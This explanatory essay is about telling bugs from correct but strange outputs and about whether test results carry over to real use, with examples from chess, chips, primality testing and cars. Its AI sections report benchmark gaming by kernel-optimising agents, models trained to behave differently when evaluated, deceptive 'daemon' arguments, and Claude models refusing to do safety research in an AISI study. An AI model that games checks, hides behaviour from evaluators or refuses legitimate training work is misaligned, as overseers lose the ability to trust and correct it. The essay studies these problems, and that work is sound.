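In March 2016, AlphaGo played a move that one commentator at first thought was a mistake. It was the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players, and it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play so early. AlphaGo's developers later found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000, which is a measure of how unusual the move was and not of its quality. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to regard the move as excellent.

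That is weaker confirmation than the Borwein integrals received. A player can win despite a poor move, and nobody can calculate the best move in a position that early in the game. Three days later, Lee played an unexpected move, and AlphaGo lost after replying with several more strange moves that really were mistakes.

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, is usually said to have made the opposite error, mistaking a fault for deep reasoning, in his May 1997 rematch with IBM's computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue was losing the first game when, on its 44th move, it rejected a line that would have prolonged the game and played a bad rook move instead. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, says in an interview in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that a bug had made it choose at random. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston recounts the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the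 move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that he could have drawn.

The evidence that the bug existed is fairly good, though it comes mainly from one designer's recollection, which became widely known only 15 years later. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* adds that the bug was gone by the second game. But there is only poor evidence that the bug decided the match. Campbell calls this his theory and admits he doesn't know whether it is true. Mig Greengard, an aide speaking with Kasparov's permission, told Foo that the move had no effect on Kasparov at all.

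In Greengard's account, a good move in the second game shook Kasparov, when Deep Blue declined a trap that computers usually fell for. After that, Kasparov trusted the machine's play and didn't look for the draw that its later mistake allowed. Some retellings seem to have confused the good move with the random one. Klint Finley applies a grandmaster's praise for "defending while ahead" to the random move, but Deep Blue was losing that game. If Greengard is right, Kasparov correctly recognised a strong move, then wrongly inferred that the later one must be strong too.

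### One wrong division

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was counting primes and adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. In June 1994, one of his counts disagreed with a published value. He searched about 3,000 lines of his code, found that his compiler was producing faulty instructions under certain settings, and for a while believed that this explained the discrepancy.

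In October, after Nicely had corrected for the compiler, he found a new discrepancy between his sums up to a trillion on a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor and on one with the older 486. The difference was far larger than rounding could explain. He traced it to a single pair of primes and then to one operation, 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) lists the checks that followed.

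| What Nicely changed | Was the answer still wrong? | What this ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the compiler's optimisations | yes | a fault in the optimiser |
| Used a second Pentium with another maker's motherboard | yes | a fault in his own machine |
| Repeated the division in another language and in a spreadsheet | yes | the original compiler |
| Disabled the processor's floating-point unit, which does the division | no | most causes outside that unit |
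| Used a 486 with the same kind of data connection (a PCI bus) | no | the connection |
| Tried a third Pentium, on display in a shop | yes | a coincidence between the first two |

Two of his checks misled him. The error once seemed to persist with the floating-point unit disabled, probably because he hadn't disabled it properly. He also calculated every sum a second way, using whole-number arithmetic to many more digits. But this code used the floating-point unit for a few steps, so its reciprocals were wrong too, and the two sums on the Pentium differed by less than the rounding error he expected. Only the comparison with a different processor exposed the fault.

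Nicely was right to suspect his own program first. He estimates that a wrong result on a Pentium was 1,000 to a million times more likely to come from software than from the processor. Evidence can still outweigh those odds, and each check in the table made a software fault less plausible.

The Pentium used a table of 2,048 entries to choose the digits of each quotient. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs this table by examining the chip under a microscope and finds 16 missing entries, five of which could cause wrong answers. Intel had blamed a faulty script, but the pattern of gaps points to a mathematical mistake in how its engineers defined the table. Intel's testers had found the flaw in May 1994, a month before Nicely's first discrepancy, and the company considered it trivial.

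Intel estimated that the Pentium flaw affected about one in nine billion random divisions. Everyone agreed that it was a bug, but they disagreed about how often users would encounter it. Both Intel and Thomas Nicely thought most users never would. IBM disagreed and stopped selling computers with the chip, and Intel eventually replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million.

### Correct by the letter and unwanted

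Some strange outputs pass the test but are not what anyone wanted. Suppose a researcher scores sorting programs only on whether the numbers they return are in order. A program that always returns an empty list gets a perfect score. The test works as designed, but the researcher forgot to require that the output contain the original numbers.

This can happen when a computer searches for programs with high scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures by copying, varying and selecting them. In one group, the scoring rule rewarded something other than what the researcher intended. In another, evolution exploited unknown bugs in the software or hardware. Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection shows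 that such surprises occur in many laboratories but not how often.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics processors, by rewriting them. A change was accepted only if the outputs stayed correct. Some early versions of one kernel seemed to run more than 1,000 times faster than the original. An agent had detected that the test software reused the same memory locations for its inputs on every repetition, so it made the kernel store its first output and return it whenever the same location came up again. The kernel passed every correctness check, even though it was returning a stored output on later repetitions instead of calculating it.

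Without the cheat, that kernel was about 93 times faster than the original. But Luo and colleagues also report a speedup of 1,101 times for a different kernel, and they consider this one real. That kernel picks the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list, and many of the test lists were no longer than that. For those lists, the new version selects everything and skips the scoring. An implausibly large speedup was therefore a sign of cheating in one case and, as far as anyone knows, of a sensible shortcut in the other. The two cases differ because the explanation for the second speedup would still hold outside the test, although that speedup also depends on how common short lists are in real use.

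*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also describes agents that hid work from the timer, stored earlier results or tampered with the test environment. Its countermeasures include randomising inputs and clearing the processor's cache before each timed run. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two language models to read the code of 453 kernels and look for cheating. These kernels had passed stricter tests and still appeared faster than the original. Six cases, about 1.3%, were confirmed. More tests reduce this behaviour, but some of it may be easier to find by reading the code.

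### Finding the cause

When a strange output turns up, it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks.

1. Reproduce it. Save the input, any random seed and an exact copy of the program, then run it again. If the program's output depends only on its input, a different answer the second time points to the machine. If the answer is the same, a passing hardware glitch is unlikely.

2. Shrink the input. Cut it in half, keep a half that still produces the oddity and repeat. Forty halvings reduce a trillion numbers to one. This shows which parts of the input don't matter, and what remains may be simple enough to check by hand. A tool can shrink the source code in the same way, by deleting instructions for as long as the oddity persists.

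3. Vary the precision, the compiler and the hardware, one at a time. A rounding error normally gets smaller when the program carries more digits, whereas the Borwein shortfall stays at 2.3 × 10^−11. If the oddity disappears with another compiler or processor, the method itself is probably sound, though the code may contain something that the language leaves undefined. If it stays, the remaining suspects are the method, any parts that all the versions share, and the possibility that the result is right.

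4. Try a related case with a known answer. In the eighth Borwein integral, replacing sinc(x/15) with sinc(x/23) keeps the shorter steps of the walk below 1 in total, so the correct result is π/2 again. Software that gets this right can handle eight factors, which rules out any fault that affects all such products. It doesn't rule out a fault peculiar to the original integral.

5. Reimplement the task from the specification, preferably with a different method. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the odds move towards a genuine result, by an amount that depends on how likely the programs are to share a mistake. Nicely's second method shows that even a few common instructions can be enough.

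6. Look for a certificate. If a reliable checker accepts one, this output is right, and the odds no longer matter. The Borwein integrals have something close to this. Taken over the whole line, the eighth is π times a fraction with 30 digits above and below the bar, which Chalkdust prints in full. Anyone with the general formula can recompute the fraction in whole-number arithmetic, where nothing gets rounded.

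The order can change when a later step takes little work. If the primality program classifies a number as composite and someone already knows two factors, the recipient can skip the first five steps.

Source code helps in most of these steps, even if the user can't follow the algorithm. A tool can record which instructions run on the strange input and on an ordinary one, then show where the two runs first differ. A bug is more likely if the strange run enters a branch that none of the previous million runs used, because programmers test such branches least. Such a trace would have distinguished the two strange moves. Deep Blue had failed to choose a move and defaulted to an arbitrary one, whereas AlphaGo had run its normal search and rated its move highest. The user can also compile the program twice and compare the intermediate values to find the first one that differs. A trace reveals much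 less about neural networks, because they run nearly the same instructions on every input.

### When "bug" is a matter of definition

People can disagree about whether an output is a bug even after someone has found its cause. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, measured how often this happens. They spent 725 hours reading 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects and classifying each by the kind of change that had resolved it. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% turned out not to be bugs, with the share ranging from 24.9% to 40.8% across projects. Some had led to improvements (9.0% of all bug reports), changes to the documentation (5.1%) or new features (3.9%).

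Bug reports can mislead anyone who uses them to judge which parts of a program are unreliable. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective in the records had never had a bug.

Someone reported that Tomcat, a web server, was ignoring a setting. The developers resolved the report by correcting the spelling of the setting's name in the documentation. If they had instead changed the program to accept the documented spelling, the same report could have counted as a bug.

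Herzig and colleagues had to make similar choices. Under their rules, a crash caused by a missing object is always a bug, but excessive memory use caused by an inefficient algorithm is only an improvement request, as in a report about a program that could use huge amounts of memory with Oracle databases. They also count changes that make an existing feature match its specification as improvements. If an output that violates the specification is a failure, some of those improvements were bug fixes, so the 33.8% figure depends partly on a definition that others needn't accept.

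The rules also left room for judgement. A second reader checked the 3,093 reports that the first had considered misclassified and classified 340 of them (11%) differently. *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) had a language model apply the original rules to 5,591 of the reports. Of the reports the model labelled as bugs, 91% were bugs, but it found only 65% of all the bugs. Some of these mismatches are surely the model's errors, and some may arise because the rules don't settle every case.

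Other estimates vary widely. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) checked 11,295 bug reports by hand and got a result near the upper end of the 27.4% to 42.9% range expected from Herzig and colleagues' data. *Bug or Not?* (2017) describes an earlier study in which fewer than half of the bug reports concerned bugs. At the low end, *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) mentions an estimate of about 500 to 600 misclassified bugs among more than 59,000 reports for the database program MySQL, or about 1%, and puts the share in its own data at 10–15%. Both the projects and the reviewers' standards differ between studies.

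A program that reports 91 as prime has a bug under any reasonable specification. People have to decide what counts as a bug only when the specification doesn't cover the behaviour or conflicts with what users want, as when METR chose how to score a model that cheats.

### The cost of dismissing oddities

Treating every strange output as a bug means discarding some correct ones. In the worked example, a tester who did this would throw out 6,000 of ten million outputs, about 1,000 of which are correct. Among any discarded results that an independent program had confirmed, about 95% would be correct.

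Recording every strange output as a failure also distorts the tester's later judgements, because the record then contains no correct output that looked strange. A tester who uses it to estimate how often correct outputs look strange will get zero, and will then treat the next strange output as a certain bug. The record seems to support the policy, but only because nobody investigated whether any of the strange outputs were correct.

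Lehman and colleagues report that when digital evolution produces a surprise, researchers tend to fix the bug or change the experiment and move on, so the story spreads only by word of mouth. Newcomers then underestimate how common such surprises are, especially since a surprise often looks predictable once someone has explained it.

Repairing a correct program can do more damage than discarding its output. Suppose a developer had seen the eighth Borwein integral and changed an integration program to round any result within a billionth of π/2 to exactly π/2. The program would still get the first seven integrals right, but it would now get the eighth wrong and hide any other difference from π/2 that small. Luo and colleagues saw their AI agents make a related mistake. When a test failed because of an unrelated bug, the agents sometimes blamed their latest optimisation and removed it, although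 it had made the kernel faster.

It therefore helps to decide separately whether to use an output and whether to change the program. When the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of a bug, a user would be unwise to rely on the output for anything important, but they can record it as unresolved and leave the code alone until they know the cause. They should also examine some outputs that look normal, since half of the failures in the example look normal too.

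## Whether good behaviour in tests carries over to use

A test result shows how a program behaves under the tester's conditions. Users may send it a different mix of inputs, some users may be looking for failures, and some programs behave differently when they are being tested. A clean test record is therefore not enough to establish claim C, that the program stays right when conditions change. What else the user needs depends on what has changed.

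### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a program that reads handwritten forms misreads every form written in pencil and no others. In the tests, one form in 1,000 was in pencil, so the failure rate was 0.1%. At a new office that uses the program, one form in 20 is in pencil, so the same program fails on 5% of forms.

There is a general limit on how much worse things can get. If no input is more than W times as common in use as it was in testing, and p is the failure probability in testing, the failure rate in use is at most

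W × p.

The failure rate is the combined frequency of all the inputs on which the program fails. If each of those inputs becomes at most W times as common, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most W. With p at one in 1,000 and W at 50, the failure rate can rise to at most 5%, which is exactly the rate in the pencil-form example. If the failures had been spread evenly over all kinds of form, the new mix would not have changed the failure rate.

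The program that always answers "composite" also reaches the limit. When the share of primes rises from one in 43 to one half, each prime becomes about 21.5 times as common, and so do the program's failures.

In other cases the limit is useless. The Fermat shortcut fails on one 64-bit number in 155 billion, but if a user enters only numbers up to 1,000, each of those numbers comes up about 18 quadrillion times as often as in the random tests. Multiplying the failure rate by that factor gives a limit of 119,000, although a failure rate can't exceed 1, or 100%. The real rate for numbers up to 1,000 is 0.3%.

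A tester who knows W can allow for it in advance. If W is 50, then to support a limit of one failure in 1,000 in use, the tester must show that the failure rate in testing is below one in 50,000. At 95% confidence, that takes about 150,000 tests without a failure instead of 2,995. Waiting until the new mix is known and drawing 2,995 fresh tests from it is usually much less work.

Testing puts no limit on how often a program fails on inputs that never occur in the tests. If such inputs make up a share s of real use, the program may fail on every one, and the overall limit becomes W × p + s. In the example, if 2% of the new office's forms are in a language missing from the tests, up to 7% of all forms may go wrong. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was an input of this kind, because Ariane 4 had never reached such a high horizontal velocity.

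### Inputs chosen by an opponent

An opponent who knows one failing input can send it every time, and primality tests face this problem in practice. Some secure messaging systems rely on a large prime that a server sends to the user's device. If the number is composite and has a suitable structure, whoever constructed it may be able to read the messages. The device therefore has to test a number that an opponent may have chosen.

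*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined how widely used software libraries handle such numbers. Most rely on the *Miller–Rabin test*, a stricter relative of the Fermat test. Each round uses a number called a base. If the bases are random, a composite passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and t rounds with probability at most (1/4)^t. Most large composites pass far less often than that, so a few rounds are enough to test randomly chosen numbers. OpenSSL, a library that secures much of the internet's traffic, relied on this and used fewer rounds for larger numbers. Its advertised error rate was below 2^−80, about one in a trillion trillion.

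Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL's default primality test accepted as prime one time in 16, the highest error rate possible with the test's two rounds. The advertised error rate of 2^−80 applied only to randomly chosen numbers. Achieving it takes 40 rounds when an opponent chooses the numbers.

Other libraries did worse because their bases were predictable. GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, started its random-number generator in the same state each time, so the bases depended only on the number under test. Albrecht and colleagues found a 1,024-bit composite that always passed GMP's recommended minimum of 15 rounds. Four other libraries picked their bases from a fixed list of primes, and the researchers could construct composites that passed however many rounds the user requested. Freivalds's check of matrix multiplication has the same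 weakness, because it protects against an opponent only if its random choices are unpredictable.

These failures didn't make every application unsafe. OpenSSL's key exchange also required (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and Albrecht and colleagues couldn't construct a harmful number that met both conditions. Several libraries changed their tests after the researchers reported the problem. However, OpenSSL's defaults stayed weak against hostile inputs, and GMP made no change at the time. The researchers recommended the Baillie–PSW test instead.

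A better guarantee doesn't depend on where the number came from. Massimo and Paterson (2020), in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, describe a test that is right with probability at least 1 − 2^−128 on every input. In principle, 64 Miller–Rabin rounds with unpredictable bases achieve this, because (1/4)^64 is 2^−128. Users of the test don't need to know W, because all the randomness comes from the test.

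The recipient of the 2,000-bit program can't add randomness to it in this way. If strangers will choose the numbers, random testing provides hardly any protection, and the recipient should use Baillie–PSW, which is known to be right on every 64-bit number.

### Cars that passed every laboratory test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

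The laboratory measured the emissions correctly, and repeating the test many more times would have given the same result. The mistake was to assume that a car behaves the same on laboratory rollers as it does on a road. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the discrepancy by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

Other researchers then looked for the cause in the code. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, built tools that search a car's firmware, the software stored in its engine computer, for known ways of recognising a test. They examined about 900 versions of such firmware, covering eight years, and detected a potential defeat device in more than 400. They also described a second family of defeat devices, in cars from Fiat Chrysler. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers,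 in a news release from UC San Diego. (A dynamometer is the set of rollers.)

This is a good argument for reading code even when nobody can fully explain it, since searching for one suspicious feature is much easier than understanding the whole program. The search worked because the researchers already knew roughly what to look for. Someone who uses cryptography to hide an exception might defeat such a search, and a neural network may have no separate instruction to find.

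### Two programs that pass the same tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers what a tester can conclude about an AI model that may contain such a switch, whatever its origin. The question is whether the model is *aligned*, meaning that it follows the intended goals and rules in all situations. The model can respond both to the conversation so far and to a signal z, which is anything it can observe that is correlated with being tested. The theorem makes three assumptions:

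- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on z.
- Two different models exist that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

So no number of tests confined to those situations can determine which of the two models the evaluator has. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's questions and the model's responses. Both sets of probabilities are the same for the two models, so any given record is as likely from one model as from the other.

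The theorem follows almost entirely from its third assumption, which already states that the tests can't separate the two models. It is still a useful reminder that more than one kind of model can get a perfect score. It doesn't show how likely the bad kind is, which depends on how people build and train models.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. A visible guardrail always surrounds the bridge in testing but is there only half the time in use, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated runs each, the two agents failed about equally often in testing.

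| Agent | Failure rate in testing | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

This fits the earlier formula. Layouts without guardrails never occurred in testing but make up half of real use, so the test results were consistent with a failure rate in real use as high as just over 50%.

The second demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it on about 1,500 examples to print one label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and another when they said it was in use. On new questions, it printed the right label every time. He then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and the model was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of them it printed neither label. In the other 960, it printed the evaluation label 959 times,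 whichever instructions it had received.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model with such a switch. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to answer the objection that training favours simple programs and would therefore avoid extra conditions. That answer is less convincing, because he rewarded the switch directly, and a switch that nobody asked for might be much less likely to develop. A change of wording could also disrupt his switch, so a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

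Santos-Grueiro objects to treating a good score as proof of how a model behaves in situations unlike the tests. He does not claim that behavioural tests are useless, that benchmarks are badly designed or that a model that behaves well is deceiving anyone. He suggests also examining the model's internal computations, which might differ even when the outputs match, but does not claim that current tools can do this reliably.

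### How well a program can recognise a test

A program can react to a test only if something in its input gives the test away. Santos-Grueiro uses information theory to derive a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use, based on how much its input reveals. A simpler version uses guessing. Suppose somebody sees one input and has to guess whether it came from testing or from use, when both are equally likely. If the best possible guesser is right with probability A, the failure rates in testing and use can differ by at most

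2A − 1.

If the inputs are indistinguishable, A is 50% and the failure rates in testing and use must be equal. The primality program meets this condition when the tester and the user both draw 64-bit numbers at random and the program has no clock, network connection or stored state. Whatever switches its code contains, the random tests would still measure its failure rate in that use.

The condition is very strict. If the best guesser is right 55% of the time, the failure rates can differ by up to 10 percentage points. For this argument alone to support a limit of one failure in 1,000, the best guesser could be right no more than 50.05% of the time, even if the program never failed in testing. This is a worst case, in which the program's failures depend on every available clue to whether it is being tested. Unless there is some reason to exclude that case, fairly realistic tests are not enough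 to guarantee a low failure rate.

### Predictors that might stop predicting

A system could behave well in tests and badly in use even if nobody designed it to. In *Open question*, an informal 2018 post, Paul Christiano imagines searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past and using it to predict the future. The search might find a system with goals of its own that predicts well only because doing so gets it selected. He calls such a system a "daemon". If conditions changed, it might no longer have a reason to predict well. Christiano writes that he doesn't know whether this is a real problem, but that not knowing is already worrying for anyone who wants a strong argument that a system is safe.

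A related post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, gives a toy model of useful but self-serving advice. Someone simulates an alien civilisation to get a design for a rocket to Neptune. A design works only if a scrambling function turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros, so a working design is easy to check but practically impossible to find. The aliens know two working designs and offer the one that also serves their own purposes. The person can confirm that it works and, having no alternative, uses it. Checking for success doesn't help with this, because the design does meet the person's one essential requirement, that it works.

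Christiano suspected that a strict limit on computation would exclude daemons. If a system reasons about whether it should predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller program could skip that reasoning and just predict. He therefore asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can ever contain a daemon. Proving that it cannot would be difficult, because the daemon's reasoning might be so mixed up with the useful computation that no efficient method could remove it.

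The first important reply, from Wei Dai, compares the problem with human evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people also want tasty food and friends, which used to help them have descendants. Pursuing these goals directly takes less computation than working everything out from the aim of having descendants, so even the smallest circuit might pursue them, and would keep doing so in an environment where they no longer helped.

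Christiano agreed and distinguished two cases. An *upstream daemon* pursues something that happened to cause good performance in training, as people pursue food. A *downstream daemon* performs well because doing so helps it achieve something else later. He thought upstream daemons were more likely but easier to deal with, because testers can try a wide range of situations and find where the daemon's goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. A downstream daemon would look for the first chance to defect unnoticed, so more varied tests might only show that no such chance had arisen. His argument about unnecessary reasoning applied only to downstream daemons.

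Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, gave a conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Some tasks require a program to learn from new data, such as classifying an image using a set of labelled images supplied with it. With enough different tasks like this, storing every answer would take too much room, so the smallest circuit may have to search for a good model itself. The model it finds needn't be the smallest one for its task. If the search produces a deceptive model on even one task, the smallest circuit for the whole set of tasks also behaves deceptively.

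Critics questioned whether the smallest circuit would search. One argued that people use machine learning only because they can't write down the direct solution, and that a program selected for speed would already contain that solution. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, where a step-by-step search seems hard to beat. The critic accepted that a table of answers would fail if there were infinitely many inputs, but still expected direct rules to be faster than learning. Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property, so someone still has to show that a deceptive inner model would arise.

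A later comment on Christiano's post accepts Hubinger's argument as a "reasonably convincing negative answer" but doesn't give up on limiting computation. The problem might be that the inner search has no such limit, and designers might be able to encourage it to follow the same precautions as the outer search.

All of this is still theoretical, and it hardly affects the primality program. That program is 250 characters long and runs for at most a million steps, so it is realistically too small to contain a system that reasons about its own future. These limits give stronger assurance of that than any number of test runs could. A model of 1.6 trillion bits, however, is easily large enough to contain such a system.

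### Evaluation awareness in current models

Researchers can measure whether AI models recognise when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this with four models from 2025 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*): OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks such as preparing data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some cases, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. Every task offered ways to do the work badly on purpose. A second AI model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's actions.

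The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but people who read flagged transcripts concluded that the flags were mistaken. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the safety research. Their stated reasons included objections to its aim and the view that a model shouldn't help to train itself.

Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways. They first counted how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test.

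| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Models that mentioned a test often went on to treat the situation as real, so a mention doesn't mean that the model had concluded it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

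They then showed the models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from an evaluation. When the real use and the simulation both involved AISI's own everyday programming tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling them apart, and the best was right 62% of the time. This is a good result for the simulation, but by the earlier formula, failure rates in testing and use could still differ by up to 24 percentage points even if nobody could beat 62%. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, mostly because the tasks were more sensitive than ordinary programming.

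If a model becomes suspicious whenever it receives a sensitive task, it will also be suspicious when a real user gives it one, so its behaviour in the test may still be representative. Recognising an unrealistic user or a fake file is more worrying, because those clues are missing in real use. Souly and colleagues believe they have partly removed clues of this kind, but not those that come from the sensitivity of the task itself.

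While working on the study, the researchers also twice saw Sonnet 4.5 refuse to help with their research, once because the work involved tricking models about whether they were being evaluated. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they are some direct evidence that the refusals in tests weren't only a reaction to artificial scenarios.

The case study can't rule out that a model would sabotage research only when it is very confident of not being caught, or only after a trigger that nobody tried. The study also covered a limited set of tasks and one kind of harm. Its results are some evidence that these models don't readily sabotage safety research in situations like those tested, which is all the researchers claim.

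A model's awareness that it is being tested can also prevent a test from producing a useful result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment.

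### Rare failures and a billion uses

Even if the tests match real use, a program that is used often enough can fail many times at a low failure rate. A program that passes 10,000 random tests without a failure has, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most three in 10,000. If people use it a billion times a day, that limit allows 300,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but 10,000 tests aren't enough to distinguish zero from 300,000. It would take about three billion tests without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day.

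Testers can learn more from each test of a language model by estimating how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, even if the chance is tiny, rather than only recording whether it gives one. Jones and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. When the harmful answer is a particular piece of text, they can calculate the probability directly, because the model assigns a probability to each successive word or part of a word. Otherwise, they estimate it by asking the same question many times.

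They then use *extreme value theory* to estimate, from the questions with the highest probabilities, how much worse the worst question will be in a larger sample. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method works with the logarithm of each probability. In their model, the logarithm for the worst question shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

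Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one in 100 million (10^−8) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 has a one in 100 chance, the worst of 100,000 one in ten, and the worst of a million about one in three. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

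Jones and colleagues compared such forecasts with results from samples up to 1,000 times larger than the originals, and most forecasts of the worst question's probability were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to warn a company that a system with no failures in testing will have some after release. The method assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as real ones and that the worst questions follow a regular pattern. It can't predict a failure with a separate cause that leaves no trace in the sample, such as a hidden trigger or a switch that responds to being tested. The first assumption fails when users learn from one another how to provoke harmful answers.

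### Learning from use

Real use provides inputs that testers don't have to invent. The safest way to collect them is to run the new program alongside the existing one and check its answers without acting on them. This works for a program that reads forms, but less well for one that drives a car, because its decisions, if acted on, would change what happens next.

The next step is a *staged release*, in which a few people use the program first and the number grows as long as nothing goes wrong. The rule of three can guide how fast it grows. After N uses without a failure, the rule puts an upper limit of 3/N on the failure rate. If the next stage has ten times as many uses, that limit allows an average of 30 failures in it, whatever N is. If the next stage is only twice as large, it allows six. Growing from 10,000 tests to a billion uses takes five tenfold steps or about 17 doublings, so doubling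 takes longer but risks fewer failures at each stage. Someone who wants 95% confidence in all five tenfold steps together can use 99% for each, which raises the limit from 30 failures to 46.

The calculation depends on somebody noticing the failures. A crash is obvious, but a slightly wrong tax figure may go unnoticed for a year. Early users may also differ from later ones. The first may be employees and volunteers, who tend to be patient and well informed, while criminals may not bother with a program until many people depend on it.

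Limiting the stakes reduces the harm from an early failure. A bank might let a new program approve payments of up to £100 and require a person to approve the rest. A million correct decisions are then evidence of a low failure rate for small payments, but not for a payment of £1 million, which the program has never been tested on. The bank has to raise the limit in steps and collect new evidence at each one. This helps against ordinary mistakes and upstream daemons, but less against a downstream daemon, which would behave well while the stakes were low.

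Every update also produces a new program, and the old record doesn't automatically apply to it. Testers can carry over some of the record by comparing the two versions on the same random inputs. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so its failure rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose the old version's record supports a limit of one failure in a million, and the two versions give identical answers on three million random inputs. That limits the rate of disagreement to about one in a million, so the limit for the new version's failure rate is about two in a million. If each of the two initial limits has 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The tester doesn't need an oracle, only a check that the answers match. With language models, two acceptable answers rarely have the same wording, so a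 judge has to decide whether each difference matters.

### Driving records

Automated driving is a well-documented attempt to establish reliability through use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND research institute calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Road accidents in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

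That assumes no deaths. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers, deaths will occur, and estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

Waymo, a robotaxi company, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance would support only the claim that the death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo therefore also compares its cars with human drivers on less extreme events, which happen often enough to measure. It reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the cities where it operates.

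This is strong evidence that the cars have had fewer serious crashes than human drivers under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because a system could avoid most common crashes and still make a rare fatal mistake. The comparison also depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate, since people don't report every crash to the police, and they drive different cars from Waymo's, on different roads and at different hours. Most of the miles were on city streets in places with little snow, so they provide hardly any evidence about icy mountain roads.

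Waymo also changed its software during those 127 million miles, so the record covers a series of versions. Pooling the miles makes sense if each version is at least as safe as the one before, and the company has tests and simulations to support that assumption. Without it, if a version had driven 10 million miles with no deaths, we could conclude only that its death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles.
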